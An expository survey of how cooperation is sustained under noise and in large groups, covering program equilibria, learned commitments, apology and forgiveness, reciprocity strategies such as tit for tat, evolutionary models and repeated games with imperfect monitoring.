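Conditional commitments normally need a court or other authority to enforce them. Computer programs that can read each other's code may not need one. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other programs' source code and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player can gain by submitting a different one.

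Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that such programs can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes the simplest method, which is to cooperate if the other program is an exact copy and defect otherwise. Tennenholtz used comparisons of this kind to prove that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to hold its payoff down. This result is called a folk theorem, after similar results about repeated games. But the method is brittle, because even slightly different versions of the same program will defect against each other. In a group that requires exact copies from everyone, one stray comment in one program is enough to end cooperation.

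A program called FairBot avoids this by reasoning about what the other program does. It searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other even though each one's decision depends on the other's. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains this using Löb's theorem. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P is provable, both will find a proof and cooperate, which makes P true. The system can prove this conditional from the programs' code, so it can prove P, and both cooperate.

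Proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find. Lin and colleagues therefore had language models write strategies as readable code and judge what another agent's code would do. This worked in simple coordination games and a foraging task on a grid, but agents that read code approximately can misjudge what it will do. In a group of ten, each agent has to read nine programs, which makes 90 readings. If each reading independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, all 90 are right only about 40% of the time.

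A program can also run the other program to see what it does. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability g, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the result. If the opponent is the same kind of program, it may start a simulation of its own, but each level has a chance g of ending the chain. The chain takes 1/g runs on average, or 20 if g is 5%. The program resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, neither player can gain by defecting if g is at most 1/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) adds that these programs also cooperate with proof-based ones.

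A low g makes the program strict, but it also lets trembles accumulate. Suppose each run, real or simulated, has a chance ε of producing a defection by mistake. A program then defects if it trembles or if it copies a defection, so its overall chance of defecting, d, satisfies

d = ε + (1−ε)(1−g)d

If ε is 1% and g is 10%, the program defects about 9% of the time. Raising g to 1/3 reduces this to about 3%, but any higher value would make defection profitable.

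### Simulation in larger groups

With N players, a program that does not cooperate outright has to simulate the N−1 others. Each run therefore starts (N−1)(1−g) further runs on average. If this number is above 1, the simulations can multiply without end. To be certain of halting, the programs need

g ≥ (N−2)/(N−1)

The minimum g is 1/2 for three players and 0.9 for eleven. Cooper and colleagues show that three programs with g below 1/2 halt with probability at most g/(1−g), or 11% when g is 0.1. Even when g equals the minimum, the average running time is infinite.

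At such high values of g, very little of the commitment is conditional. In a group of eleven with g = 0.9, each of the other ten players cooperates 90% of the time even with a player that always defects. The defector therefore loses, on average, its share of one other player's contribution. If the group shares a doubled pot, the defector saves 1 unit and loses about 0.36, including its share of the contribution it didn't make.

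A program can keep g low by simulating one other player, chosen at random, and copying it. Cooper and colleagues found that this sustains cooperation in a three-player prisoner's dilemma if g is at most 1/3. In a group of eleven with g = 0.1, one permanent defector would cause each of the others to defect 47% of the time. This collective sanction also harms players who did nothing wrong, and it fails in games that need a targeted one. In one such game, the first player can punish the second or third only by taking money from one and giving it to the other. If a simulation shows the second player defecting, the first cannot tell whether the second started it or was reacting to the third, and so cannot tell which of them to punish.

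Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below g. If the count is zero, it acts without simulating anyone. Otherwise it simulates all the programs on versions of the sequence with some of the first numbers removed. The simulated programs therefore get lower counts, so every chain of simulations ends. The result resembles a repeated game that ends with probability g after each round and in which everyone can see who defected first.

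Most of these simulations are duplicates. A program that stores its results needs to run only N distinct simulations for each step of the count, for a total of 99 on average with eleven players and g = 0.1. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any number of players whose programs share random numbers. It covers all achievable outcomes that give each player strictly more than it could secure alone.

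Without shared random numbers, some of these outcomes cannot be achieved. Suppose three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, but one lawyer cannot stop a defector. Now suppose the first pirate's program defects three quarters of the time, based on its own random numbers. The other two programs can each detect this independently at most three quarters of the time, so both hire lawyers at most 56% of the time, and the first pirate averages at least 10.75 pieces.

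Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that learn about each other only through simulation cannot sustain full cooperation in this game without shared randomness. Independent random numbers are enough in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's action. The common pot is such a game, because each contribution adds the same amount whatever the others give.

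### Agents that learn to commit

The mechanisms so far give the agents a fixed rule or program. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, instead trained agents to decide what to promise. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself. The agents then see all the proposals and decide whether to commit to them. If all commit, the environment enforces the proposals; otherwise, each agent chooses its action independently.

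In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose and commit to cooperation, and to defect whenever they had no agreement. Agents trained separately without commitments learned to defect. Zhu and colleagues also tested a public goods game that multiplied contributions by 1.5, with groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents. The agents accepted joint proposals more than 99% of the time at every group size. If the agents in the group of ten declined independently, each declined at most about 0.1% of the time.

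That result is for agents that trained together. The protocol still requires unanimity, so agents that sometimes declined for unrelated reasons would lose agreements as easily as parties under the strict clause. Zhu and colleagues also considered a two-player game against an agent that always proposes defection. The trained agent rejects the proposal and defects, which protects it from exploitation. With one such agent in a group of ten, the same response would leave the other nine without an agreement, even though they could still gain by cooperating among themselves.

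### Repairing a broken agreement

The longer an agreement lasts, the more chances its members have to break it by accident. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) simulates a population of 100 players who meet in pairs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. More successful strategies spread by imitation. Before playing, a pair can agree to cooperate in every round. A player who defects must compensate the other, and the agreement ends. In the main version, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, compensation is 4, and a game lasts ten rounds on average. If each player defects by mistake 10% of the time, the first mistake comes after about five rounds on average.

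At first, the players had no way to apologise. The most successful ones proposed agreements, kept them, and usually defected for the rest of the game after an agreement was broken. Populations that could make agreements cooperated more than those that could not, even though one mistake could permanently end cooperation between a pair.

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues then let players who had defected continue the agreement by paying their partner an apology. If the apology cost less than cooperating, players could profit by defecting and apologising in every round. These players took over, and cooperation fell below its level without apologies. Apologies worked best when they cost more than cooperating but less than the compensation for breaking the agreement (between 1 and 4 in the main version). Apologising was then still worthwhile for players who had defected by mistake, while deliberate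 defectors gained nothing from it.

According to *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (2018), apologies can also work without being costly if nobody can fake them. Prior agreements seem to matter too, since *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* (2021) reports that apologies are uncommon between players who have made no commitments to each other, especially when apologising is costly.

The model of Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues covers only pairs, and apologies could become a heavy burden in a large group. If each of 100 members fails in 1% of rounds, an average of one member per round would owe an apology to the other 99.

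### Starting an institution

Agreements between people usually depend on an institution to enforce them, and a group may have to create that institution itself. *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem* (Anagnou, Salge and Lewis, 2025) models a group whose members can free ride, contribute, or contribute and also monitor the others. Contributing reduces a member's payoff by 1, while punishment reduces a free rider's expected payoff by 5 times the share of members who monitor. Contributing is therefore the better choice only if more than a fifth of the members monitor. The institution sustains itself if there are enough monitors and contributors; otherwise, free riding takes over. Conditional promises to monitor once enough others do would solve this problem if the group already had a way to enforce them.

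Anagnou and colleagues found that misperceptions could help instead. They multiplied each agent's expected punishment by a random factor that was as likely to be above 1 as below it. The institution could then start with fewer monitors and contributors, especially if the errors were large. For example, if 10% of members are monitors, the true expected punishment is 0.5, which is too low to make members contribute. Members who think it is a quarter of that still free ride, but those who think it is four times as high expect to lose 2, so they contribute.

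This noise is an equal mix of fourfold overestimates and fourfold underestimates, which averages about twice the true punishment, although Anagnou and colleagues describe it as unbiased. Part of the benefit therefore probably comes from overestimation. In a separate test, the institution also started more easily when every member overestimated the punishment by 50%.

By contrast, errors that added or subtracted a random amount, regardless of the true punishment, moved the group unpredictably between free riding and cooperation, so they could destroy an institution as well as start one. Anagnou and colleagues suggest that members would need to agree on the true risk of punishment once cooperation was under way.

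## Reciprocity under noise, from pairs to groups

Players who meet repeatedly can keep cooperation going without an agreement or an institution, because each can respond to a defection in the next round. How harshly they should respond depends on how often defections are accidents.

The harshest response is permanent retaliation, never cooperating again after a single defection. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it deters defection only if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2. Tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, requires a δ of at least 2/3. Axelrod (2000) restates the theorem behind this result in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*. Players must be more patient under tit for tat because a player that defects once and then cooperates suffers only one round of punishment.

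Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments for this game around 1980, and tit for tat won both. Permanent retaliation came 52nd of 62 entries in the second tournament, and last among the 39 that never defected first. Some opponents defected once to see what would happen, and permanent retaliation then defected for the rest of the match. The tournaments had no noise, but Axelrod points out that a single mistake would set off the same response.

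### Two tit-for-tat players

Tit for tat copes badly with mistakes, even though it forgives after one round. Suppose each intended action turns into its opposite with probability ε. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other copies the defection in the next round, the first copies it in the round after that, and they take turns defecting. A second mistake breaks the alternation, but it is as likely to leave both players defecting as cooperating. Mutual defection, like mutual cooperation, lasts until another mistake.

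If one player cooperates with probability p in some round, the other cooperates in the next with probability

(1−ε)p + ε(1−p)

This multiplies the probability's distance from 1/2 by 1−2ε each round. At ε = 1%, the distance halves about every 34 rounds. A lower failure rate slows the decline, but the players still end up cooperating half the time. They then average 2.25 points a round instead of 3, the same as two players tossing coins. Per Molander published this result in 1985.

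Misperceptions do the same damage, because a player that wrongly sees a defection responds with a real one. The outcome is worse if mistakes can only turn cooperation into defection, because nothing ends mutual defection once it starts and cooperation eventually disappears.

### Forgiving some defections

Generous tit for tat always tries to cooperate after the other player cooperates, and forgives a defection with probability q. Between two such players, a mistake provokes retaliation with probability 1−q, which provokes further retaliation with probability 1−q, and so on. Each mistake therefore leads to about 1/q defections in total, including the mistake itself. Counting accidental cooperation as well, the long-run share of cooperative moves is

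(q + ε − 2εq) / (q + 2ε − 2εq)

With ε = 1%, the cooperation rate is 50% if q = 0, 91.5% if q = 0.1, and 97.1% if q = 1/3. Most of the gain comes from a small amount of forgiveness. Forgiving every defection (q = 1) would raise the rate only to 99% and leave the player defenceless against defectors.

The most generous safe value of q depends on the payoffs. Write R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1), T for defecting alone (5) and S for cooperating alone (0). Without noise or discounting, an opponent can try to exploit a generous player in two ways:

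- It can defect once and then cooperate. It gains T−R immediately and loses R−S in the next round with probability 1−q.
- It can defect in every round. It then gets T with probability q and P otherwise, compared with R for cooperating.

Neither pays if q is no higher than

min(1 − (T−R)/(R−S), (R−P)/(T−P))

*Overview of past Tournaments*, in the documentation for the Axelrod library of such strategies, gives this formula. With the payoffs above, its two limits are 1/3 and 1/2, so a player can safely forgive up to a third of defections. Discounting lowers the first limit to 1 − 2/(3δ), which is 26% at δ = 0.9 and zero at δ = 2/3.

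In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund had strategies compete in a simulated population whose members made errors. The philosopher Patrick Grim reports that generous tit for tat, with q = 1/3, eventually won, rather than tit for tat. But Timmermans (2021) compared several strategies in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise* and found that those that cooperate best with their own kind under noise are generally the most forgiving, which also makes them easier to exploit.

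### Contrition and win-stay, lose-shift

Contrite tit for tat avoids this problem by forgiving only retaliation that the player has brought on itself. Both players begin in good standing. A player loses its good standing by defecting without justification and regains it by cooperating. Defection is justified only if the player is in good standing and its opponent is not. If Ann defects by mistake, Bob defects once in return, while Ann cooperates and does not retaliate. Both are then in good standing and cooperate again.

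Unlike generous tit for tat, this strategy punishes every deliberate defection. But it relies on the players agreeing about what happened. If Bob wrongly thinks Ann has defected, he punishes her and considers himself justified. Ann sees an unprovoked defection and punishes him in turn, which Bob also considers unprovoked. They then take turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players would.

Under win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, a player repeats its last action if it received 5 or 3 and switches if it received 1 or 0, regardless of who was at fault. When Ann defects by mistake, she receives 5 and defects again, while Bob receives 0 and switches to defection. Both then receive 1, so both switch back to cooperation.

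The table shows how each strategy does against itself at ε = 1%.

| Strategy | Defections per mistake | Long-run cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | continue until another mistake | 50% |
| Generous tit for tat, q = 1/3 | 3 on average | 97% |
| Contrite tit for tat | 2 | 98% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3 | 97% |

Win-stay, lose-shift is the easiest of the three repairs to exploit. Against a permanent defector, it alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector averages 3 points a round, as much as it would get from mutual cooperation. With these payoffs, a player that defects once gets 5 and then 1, the same total as getting 3 twice by cooperating, so even slight discounting of the later round makes defection the better choice.

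### Noisy tournaments

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared the three repairs by testing them under noise against the strategies from Axelrod's second tournament. Generous tit for tat was highly effective against these opponents, which had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit for tat also did well and was even better at restoring cooperation when the other players had adapted. Win-stay, lose-shift did poorly, with or without added generosity.

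*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) restored the surviving programs from around 1980 and ran the tournament again. In 25,000 repetitions without noise, tit for tat won 63% of the time. When each move had a 1% chance of being reversed, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and several programs from the middle of the ranking rose to the top. The new winner cooperated 61% of the time, compared with 70% for tit for tat.

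Otto Borufsen's program, one of those that overtook tit for tat, finished tenth. It plays much like tit for tat but has extra rules for escaping mutual defection and alternating retaliation. It also stops cooperating with opponents that seem to act randomly or mostly defect. It had come third in the original tournament, where such situations were rarer. Knight and colleagues caution that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the programmers might have included more error correction if they had expected noise.

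### Reciprocity in groups

Reciprocity has a further difficulty with more than two players. In a public goods game, a player that withholds its contribution to punish one member also harms all the others, who did nothing wrong and may retaliate.

Cooperation under permanent retaliation also breaks down sooner in a group than in a pair. With ten players and ε = 1%, it lasts about 10 rounds.

In 2014, Flávio Pinheiro and colleagues looked for strategies that could cope better. In simulated populations, they tested every way a player could respond to the number of members that cooperated in the previous round. A simple strategy called all-or-none often prevailed. It cooperates after a round in which everyone cooperated or everyone defected, and defects after any other round. With two players, this is win-stay, lose-shift.

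When a single member of an all-or-none group fails to cooperate, everyone tries to defect in the next round. If they all succeed, they have acted alike, so they all try to cooperate again. The group then recovers from one mistake in two rounds, whatever its size. But another mistake during the round of defection delays the recovery, and such a mistake becomes more likely as the group grows.

All the members see the same history and therefore always intend the same action. They act alike if none of them makes a mistake, or in the very rare case that all do. This happens with probability

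(1−ε)^N + ε^N

whether they meant to cooperate or defect. In the long run, the members therefore try to cooperate in about (1−ε)^N of all rounds. They all succeed in the same fraction of those attempts, so rounds of full cooperation make up about (1−ε)^(2N) of the total.

| Group size N | Rounds in which all try to cooperate | Rounds in which all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 96% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% |
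| 100 | 37% | 13% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The result depends on the kind of mistake. If members can fail to cooperate but never cooperate by accident, everyone defects when the group means to defect, and the group tries to cooperate again in the next round. It then tries to cooperate in 1/(2−(1−ε)^N) of all rounds, which is 61% for a group of 100 and never less than half. Accidental cooperation helps two tit-for-tat players escape mutual defection, but here it prevents the group from trying again in the next round.

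Larger groups also give each member less reason to cooperate. In the doubled common pot, a member that withholds its 1 unit saves 1−2/N, and causes the group to defect in the next round. But this matters only if none of the other members fails, since otherwise the group would have defected anyway. For very patient players, contributing is worthwhile if

(1−ε)^(N−1) × (1−2ε) ≥ 1 − 2/N

At ε = 1%, this holds for groups of up to 14. If the pot triples contributions, the limit is 72. Above these sizes, all-or-none is no longer an equilibrium, because other members' mistakes trigger punishment so often that cooperating does little to prevent it.

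### Why reciprocity rarely evolves in large groups

These calculations start with a group in which everyone already reciprocates. In 1988, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson asked whether reciprocity could become common in a population where it was rare. In their model, individuals form groups at random and play a repeated N-player prisoner's dilemma. Reciprocators cooperate in the first round and continue if at least a certain number of the others cooperated in the previous round. Defectors never cooperate. Strategies that earn more become more common.

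*Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) summarises the finding that natural selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about 10 unless the members are very closely related. In groups of 100 or 1,000, cooperation is virtually impossible through reciprocity and kinship alone.

An example with the doubled pot shows why. Suppose that the game lasts 100 rounds, that nobody makes mistakes, and that reciprocators continue only if everyone cooperated. In the first round, a reciprocator earns 1−2/N less than it would by defecting. It gains 1 in each of the other 99 rounds, but only if all the other members are reciprocators too. If reciprocators make up a share x of the population, the chance of that is x^(N−1), so they do better than defectors if

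99 × x^(N−1) > 1 − 2/N

To spread, reciprocators must already make up 17% of the population when groups have four members, 59% when they have ten, and 95% when they have a hundred. This is because a few reciprocators among defectors almost never meet enough other reciprocators. The formula is the same as for a unanimity rule, with the share of defectors as the failure rate.

Trembles make this harder by shortening the period in which reciprocators recover their initial loss. At ε = 1%, a group of ten reciprocators gets only about nine further rounds of cooperation instead of 99, so the required share rises from 59% to about three quarters. A group of a hundred gets only 0.6 further rounds on average, which is too few to make up for the loss in the first round, so defectors do better even if everyone else is a reciprocator.

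### Relatives and graded contributions

Boyd later found that his earlier models had underestimated the effect of kinship because they used a fixed degree of relatedness between group members and did not account for how relatives cluster. If two members have inherited the same gene from a common ancestor, other members of their group are more likely to have it too. Some groups can therefore contain many reciprocators even when reciprocators are rare overall. This helps reciprocators in the same way that correlated failures help groups under a unanimity rule.

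Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, derive the relatedness that reciprocators need in order to spread. Let θ be the share of the group that must cooperate for a reciprocator to continue. The required relatedness is at most about

A / (A + B)

Here A is −ln(1−θ), and B is the logarithm of a ratio. The numerator is a reciprocator's total gain in later rounds when the group just meets the threshold, and the denominator is its loss from cooperating alone in the first round. The formula assumes large groups and does not include group size.

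Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, and the gain in each later round equals the initial loss. B is then ln 99, or about 4.6. If θ is 40%, reciprocators need a relatedness of 10%, slightly less than that of first cousins. If θ is 80%, they need 26%, about the same as half-siblings, and if θ is 99%, they need 50%, the same as full siblings. The model has no trembles, but with ε = 1%, a large group would need θ somewhat below 99% to keep cooperating despite them. Even at 95%, the required relatedness is 39%.

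Another reply drops the assumption that players either cooperate fully or not at all. Takezawa and Price (2010), in *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"*, let players vary the size of their contributions and match what others gave. Reciprocity then took over from a much wider range of starting points, because a few defectors reduced contributions without immediately ending them. Graded contributions did more to help an established group survive than to get cooperation started, since reciprocators could realistically invade a population consisting entirely of defectors only when cooperation was close to its maximum efficiency.

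### Longer memory

Players who remember more than one round can punish for longer, or work out who made a mistake. In 2017, Christian Hilbe and colleagues studied versions of all-or-none that cooperate only if the members acted alike in each of the last several rounds. The two-round version punishes a defection for at least two rounds. With the doubled pot and ε = 1%, this longer punishment makes contributing worthwhile for very patient players in groups of up to 50, instead of 14.

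Accidents also trigger the longer punishment. The members try to cooperate only after two rounds without a mistake, which means in about (1−ε)^(2N) of rounds. A group of ten therefore tries to cooperate in 82% of rounds instead of 90%. A group of 50 tries in only 37%, although its members no longer have a reason to defect deliberately.

Yohsuke Murase and Seung Ki Baek looked for strategies that correct errors without inviting exploitation, which they call friendly rivals. A group of friendly rivals cooperates almost all the time when mistakes are rare enough, and no opponent can earn more in the long run than a friendly rival in the same group. The strategy keeps cooperating when everyone has cooperated, accepts punishment for its own mistakes, and punishes the mistakes of others. It also takes any opportunity to restore cooperation, and otherwise defects.

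For two players, this combines the strengths of contrite tit for tat with a defence against exploitation. Murase and Baek extended it to any number of players in 2021, but their strategy requires a memory of the last 2N−1 rounds. With ten players, that is 19 rounds and 190 individual actions. At ε = 1%, only 15% of such periods contain no mistakes, and the average is about two.

The guarantee of almost full cooperation applies to a fixed group as ε approaches zero. Like trembling-hand perfection, it does not imply that a large group will cooperate at a given failure rate.

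### Tolerance and free riding

A simpler way to keep cooperation going despite mistakes is to ignore a few of them. Suppose the members of a group cooperate until more than k of them fail in the same round, then stop for good. In a group of 100 with ε = 1%, raising k from 0 to 5 extends cooperation from an average of 1.6 rounds to about 1,900.

But a group that tolerates five accidental failures also lets five free riders go unpunished. If five members never contribute, they use up the whole allowance, and the first accidental failure among the other 95 ends cooperation after an average of 1.6 rounds.

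A single free rider does less damage but still reduces the expected duration from 1,900 rounds to about 300. With a doubled pot, the free rider earns nearly twice as much as a contributor in each of those rounds. Free riding is therefore profitable for the first member that tries it unless δ is above about 0.998.

The same conflict appears when strategies evolve. The next table uses the earlier example of 100 rounds, a doubled pot and no mistakes, with groups of ten formed at random. Each row gives the share of reciprocators the population needs before they spread, the share at which it settles, and how many groups then keep cooperating.

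| Defectors tolerated | Share needed to spread | Share at which it settles | Groups that keep cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 47% | 90% | 73% |
| 2 | 39% | 69% | 37% |
| 3 | 35% | 44% | 9% |

Tolerance makes it easier for reciprocators to get started, but it also allows defectors to do well among them. Defectors become more common until so many groups exceed the tolerated number of defectors that defecting no longer gives an advantage. With a tolerance of four, reciprocators never do better than defectors, because six contributors gain too little from the pot to make up for the risk of contributing alongside free riders.

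Boyd and colleagues see an example of such tolerance in American public radio, which survives on voluntary contributions from a small fraction of its listeners. This tolerance cannot explain cases where almost everyone takes part. Among the Turkana of East Africa, for example, virtually all men join in warfare, although no formal institutions force them to. Boyd and colleagues suggest that people sustain this kind of cooperation by punishing those who do not contribute. A modest number of punishers can be enough to make everyone else contribute, so punishment can spread at low relatedness and still lead to high levels of cooperation.

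Punishing others reduces the punisher's own payoff, so members who contribute but leave the punishing to others do better. Henrich and Boyd show that this advantage is small when almost everyone means to cooperate, because only accidental failures then need punishing. With N members and an error rate of ε, a punisher has about Nε failures to punish per round, or one in a group of 100 at ε = 1%.

In their model, people usually copy the most successful members, but also have some tendency to copy the majority. Without punishment, people would keep cooperating only if the tendency to copy the majority were the stronger of the two. To keep them punishing, that tendency needs a weight of only about ε times the punisher's loss divided by the punished person's loss. If the punisher loses a third as much as the person punished, a weight of about 0.3% is enough at ε = 1%.

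Targeted sanctions also let a group forgive each member a few failures over time, instead of forgiving the whole group a few failures per round. A reliable member with ε = 1% has about a 0.1% chance of failing three or more times in 20 rounds, while a permanent defector reaches three failures by the third round. A group that punishes members after their third failure would therefore catch free riders quickly and rarely punish any particular reliable member by mistake. Among 100 reliable members, however, the chance that at least one reaches three failures within 20 rounds is still about 10%. The group must also know which members failed, not only how many.

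## Large groups that observe one another imperfectly

A group that wants to punish only the members who failed must first identify them, which becomes harder as the group grows. Firms in a large market may see only the price, and people who share a pasture may see only how much grass is left. Game theorists call this imperfect monitoring. After each round, players receive a signal that depends on what everyone did but does not fully reveal it.

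The folk theorem for repeated games suggests that such a group can cooperate if its members are patient enough. In 1994, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved a version for players who see only a noisy public signal. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, note that folk theorems hold in almost all models of repeated games.

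But these theorems fix the group size N and then let the discount factor δ approach 1. For each N, some δ below 1 is high enough to sustain cooperation, but the required δ may rise quickly as the group grows. A player with δ = 0.99 gives all future rounds combined 99 times the weight of the present one. That may be enough in a group of ten but far too little in a group of 10,000, where one member's behaviour is much harder to detect. Games between very patient players also have so many equilibria that the folk theorem gives little guidance on whether a large group should punish individuals or everyone at once.

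### Price wars

The standard model of punishing everyone comes from *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984). In it, the firms in a cartel agree to restrict their output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' output, and the price also depends on random changes in demand. A low price could therefore mean that a firm has produced too much or that demand has fallen.

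The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all raise output to the level they would choose without a cartel, keep it there for a fixed time, and then return to the agreement. A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but makes such a price war more likely. The agreement holds if the extra risk offsets the extra profit.

In this equilibrium, no firm ever overproduces, and all the firms know it. Price wars still break out when demand happens to be low. The firms go through with them although nobody is to blame, because if they didn't, they would have no reason to restrict output the rest of the time. The firms sell identical products in a single market and can change only how much they produce, so they could not punish one firm without punishing the rest, even if they suspected it of overproducing.

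In one example, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks, and each price war lasts ten weeks. The cartel then has about one price war a year and spends a fifth of its time in them. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. In Green and Porter's model, price wars sustain the cartel, though economists had often interpreted them as evidence that a cartel was collapsing.

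### When one bit is enough

David Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand could not, because each would try to leave the work to the others. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) examines how much patience and information a group needs to cooperate despite this temptation.

The first example is a game in which each player's payoff is the fraction of the group that cooperates, minus a constant, here 1/2, if that player cooperates. After each round, a one-bit public signal shows only whether anyone defected. If nobody ever defects by accident, the players can cooperate until the signal shows a defection and then defect forever. A defector gains slightly less than 1/2 now and loses 1/2 in every later round, so a discount factor of 1/2 is high enough to sustain cooperation. This is true for two players or a million, because a single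 defection always changes the signal.

This no longer works when players sometimes defect by accident, independently of one another. If each of 1,000 players fails 1% of the time, the signal indicates a defection in 99.996% of rounds even when everyone means to cooperate. A deliberate defection changes the signal only if the other 999 players all succeed, which happens about once in 23,000 rounds.

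A signal that reports whether more than ten players defected works better, because a deliberate defection changes it in about 12% of rounds. But this chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, so it is only 0.4% in a group of a million with the threshold at 10,000 defections. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that for a fixed δ, no one-bit signal can sustain cooperation in arbitrarily large groups. The number of bits per round has to grow in proportion to N.

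### Channel capacity

Sugaya and Wolitzky compare different kinds of monitoring using channel capacity, a measure from information theory. An observer starts out uncertain which players actually cooperated, and the signal removes some of that uncertainty. Its channel capacity, C, is the most uncertainty it can remove on average in one round, whatever the players intend to do.

A yes-or-no signal has a capacity of at most one bit, or ln 2 ≈ 0.69 in the natural units of the theorem below. A market price can take many values, but if random demand adds a fixed amount of noise to it, its capacity has an upper limit that does not depend on the number of firms. By contrast, eBay and Airbnb publish separate ratings for each user, so their capacity grows in proportion to N. Cooperation depends on the capacity per player, C/N.

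### A limit on cooperation

Call a player's temptation the amount it could gain in one round by departing from its equilibrium strategy. If the players tremble independently with probability ε, then in every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game

average temptation ≤ √(δ/(1−δ) × C/N) × κ × ū

Here ū is the difference between a player's highest and lowest possible payoff in a round, and κ = √2 × (1−2ε)/ε. The average covers all players and all rounds, with less weight on later rounds. When (1−δ)N/C is large, the right-hand side is close to zero, so players can cooperate only to the extent that they give up almost no payoff by doing so.

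The proof starts from a result in Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*. To deter a defection, the signal must respond to it, and future payoffs must respond to the signal before discounting makes them unimportant. But payoffs can vary only so much in total, so a strong reaction to one round's signal leaves less room to react to others. The temptation that a group can overcome is therefore at most

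√(δ/(1−δ) × detectability × payoff variance)

where detectability measures how much the defection changes the probabilities of the signals.

The next step limits detectability. A player's intention affects the signal only through the player's action. Trembles make both actions possible whatever the player intends, so a signal that responds strongly to a defection must also carry a lot of information about that player during normal play. The factor κ converts between the strength of that response and the amount of information.

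Because the trembles are independent, learning about one player reveals nothing about another. The amounts of information about each player therefore add up to at most C, so the average per player is at most C/N. This limit applies however the information is shared, even if a mediator collects all the signals and privately advises each player what to do.

With a failure rate of 10%, κ is about 11.3. If δ is also 0.99, the signal provides one bit, and payoffs range over 1 unit, then the limit on temptation falls below 0.1 only at about 880,000 players. Below about 8,800 players, the limit exceeds the range of payoffs, so it rules nothing out. The table shows how these two group sizes depend on the assumptions.

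| Failure rate ε | Discount factor δ | Bits per round | Limit equals the payoff range | Limit equals a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | 1 | 8,800 | 880,000 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 1 | 800 | 80,000 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 10 | 88,000 | 8.8 million |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1 | 1.3 million | 130 million |

In the game above, the temptation to defect is a third of the payoff range. Under the first row's assumptions, the theorem therefore rules out full cooperation only above about 79,000 players. With 880,000 players, it still allows cooperation up to 30% of the time.

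Real limits may be much lower, so the theorem is more useful for showing how patience and information must grow with group size than for predicting the largest group that can cooperate. If the capacity of the signal stays the same, a group ten times as large needs players who value roughly ten times as many future rounds. The last row shows that the formula becomes less restrictive as trembles become rarer, which fits the example without trembles, where one bit was enough for any group.

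### Signals that hide individuals

Pai and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by asking how well a signal hides each player's action. They borrowed a measure called differential privacy, which computer scientists use to protect people in databases. A signal is private in this sense if changing one player's action multiplies the probability of any set of signals by at most e^α, plus a small allowance γ. With payoffs between 0 and 1, they proved that each player's temptation is at most

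δ/(1−δ) × (α + γ)

Only the threat of future punishment keeps a player from defecting for an immediate gain, and that punishment can depend only on the signal. If defecting barely changes the signal, it therefore barely changes the expected punishment.

Suppose a group publishes the actions of ten randomly chosen members after each round. Each defection has a 10/N chance of being in the sample, so α is 0 and γ is 10/N. At δ = 0.99, the limit on temptation is 990/N, which falls to 0.1 at 9,900 players. With the same sample and a 10% failure rate, Sugaya and Wolitzky's formula gives a value that low only at 8.8 million players.

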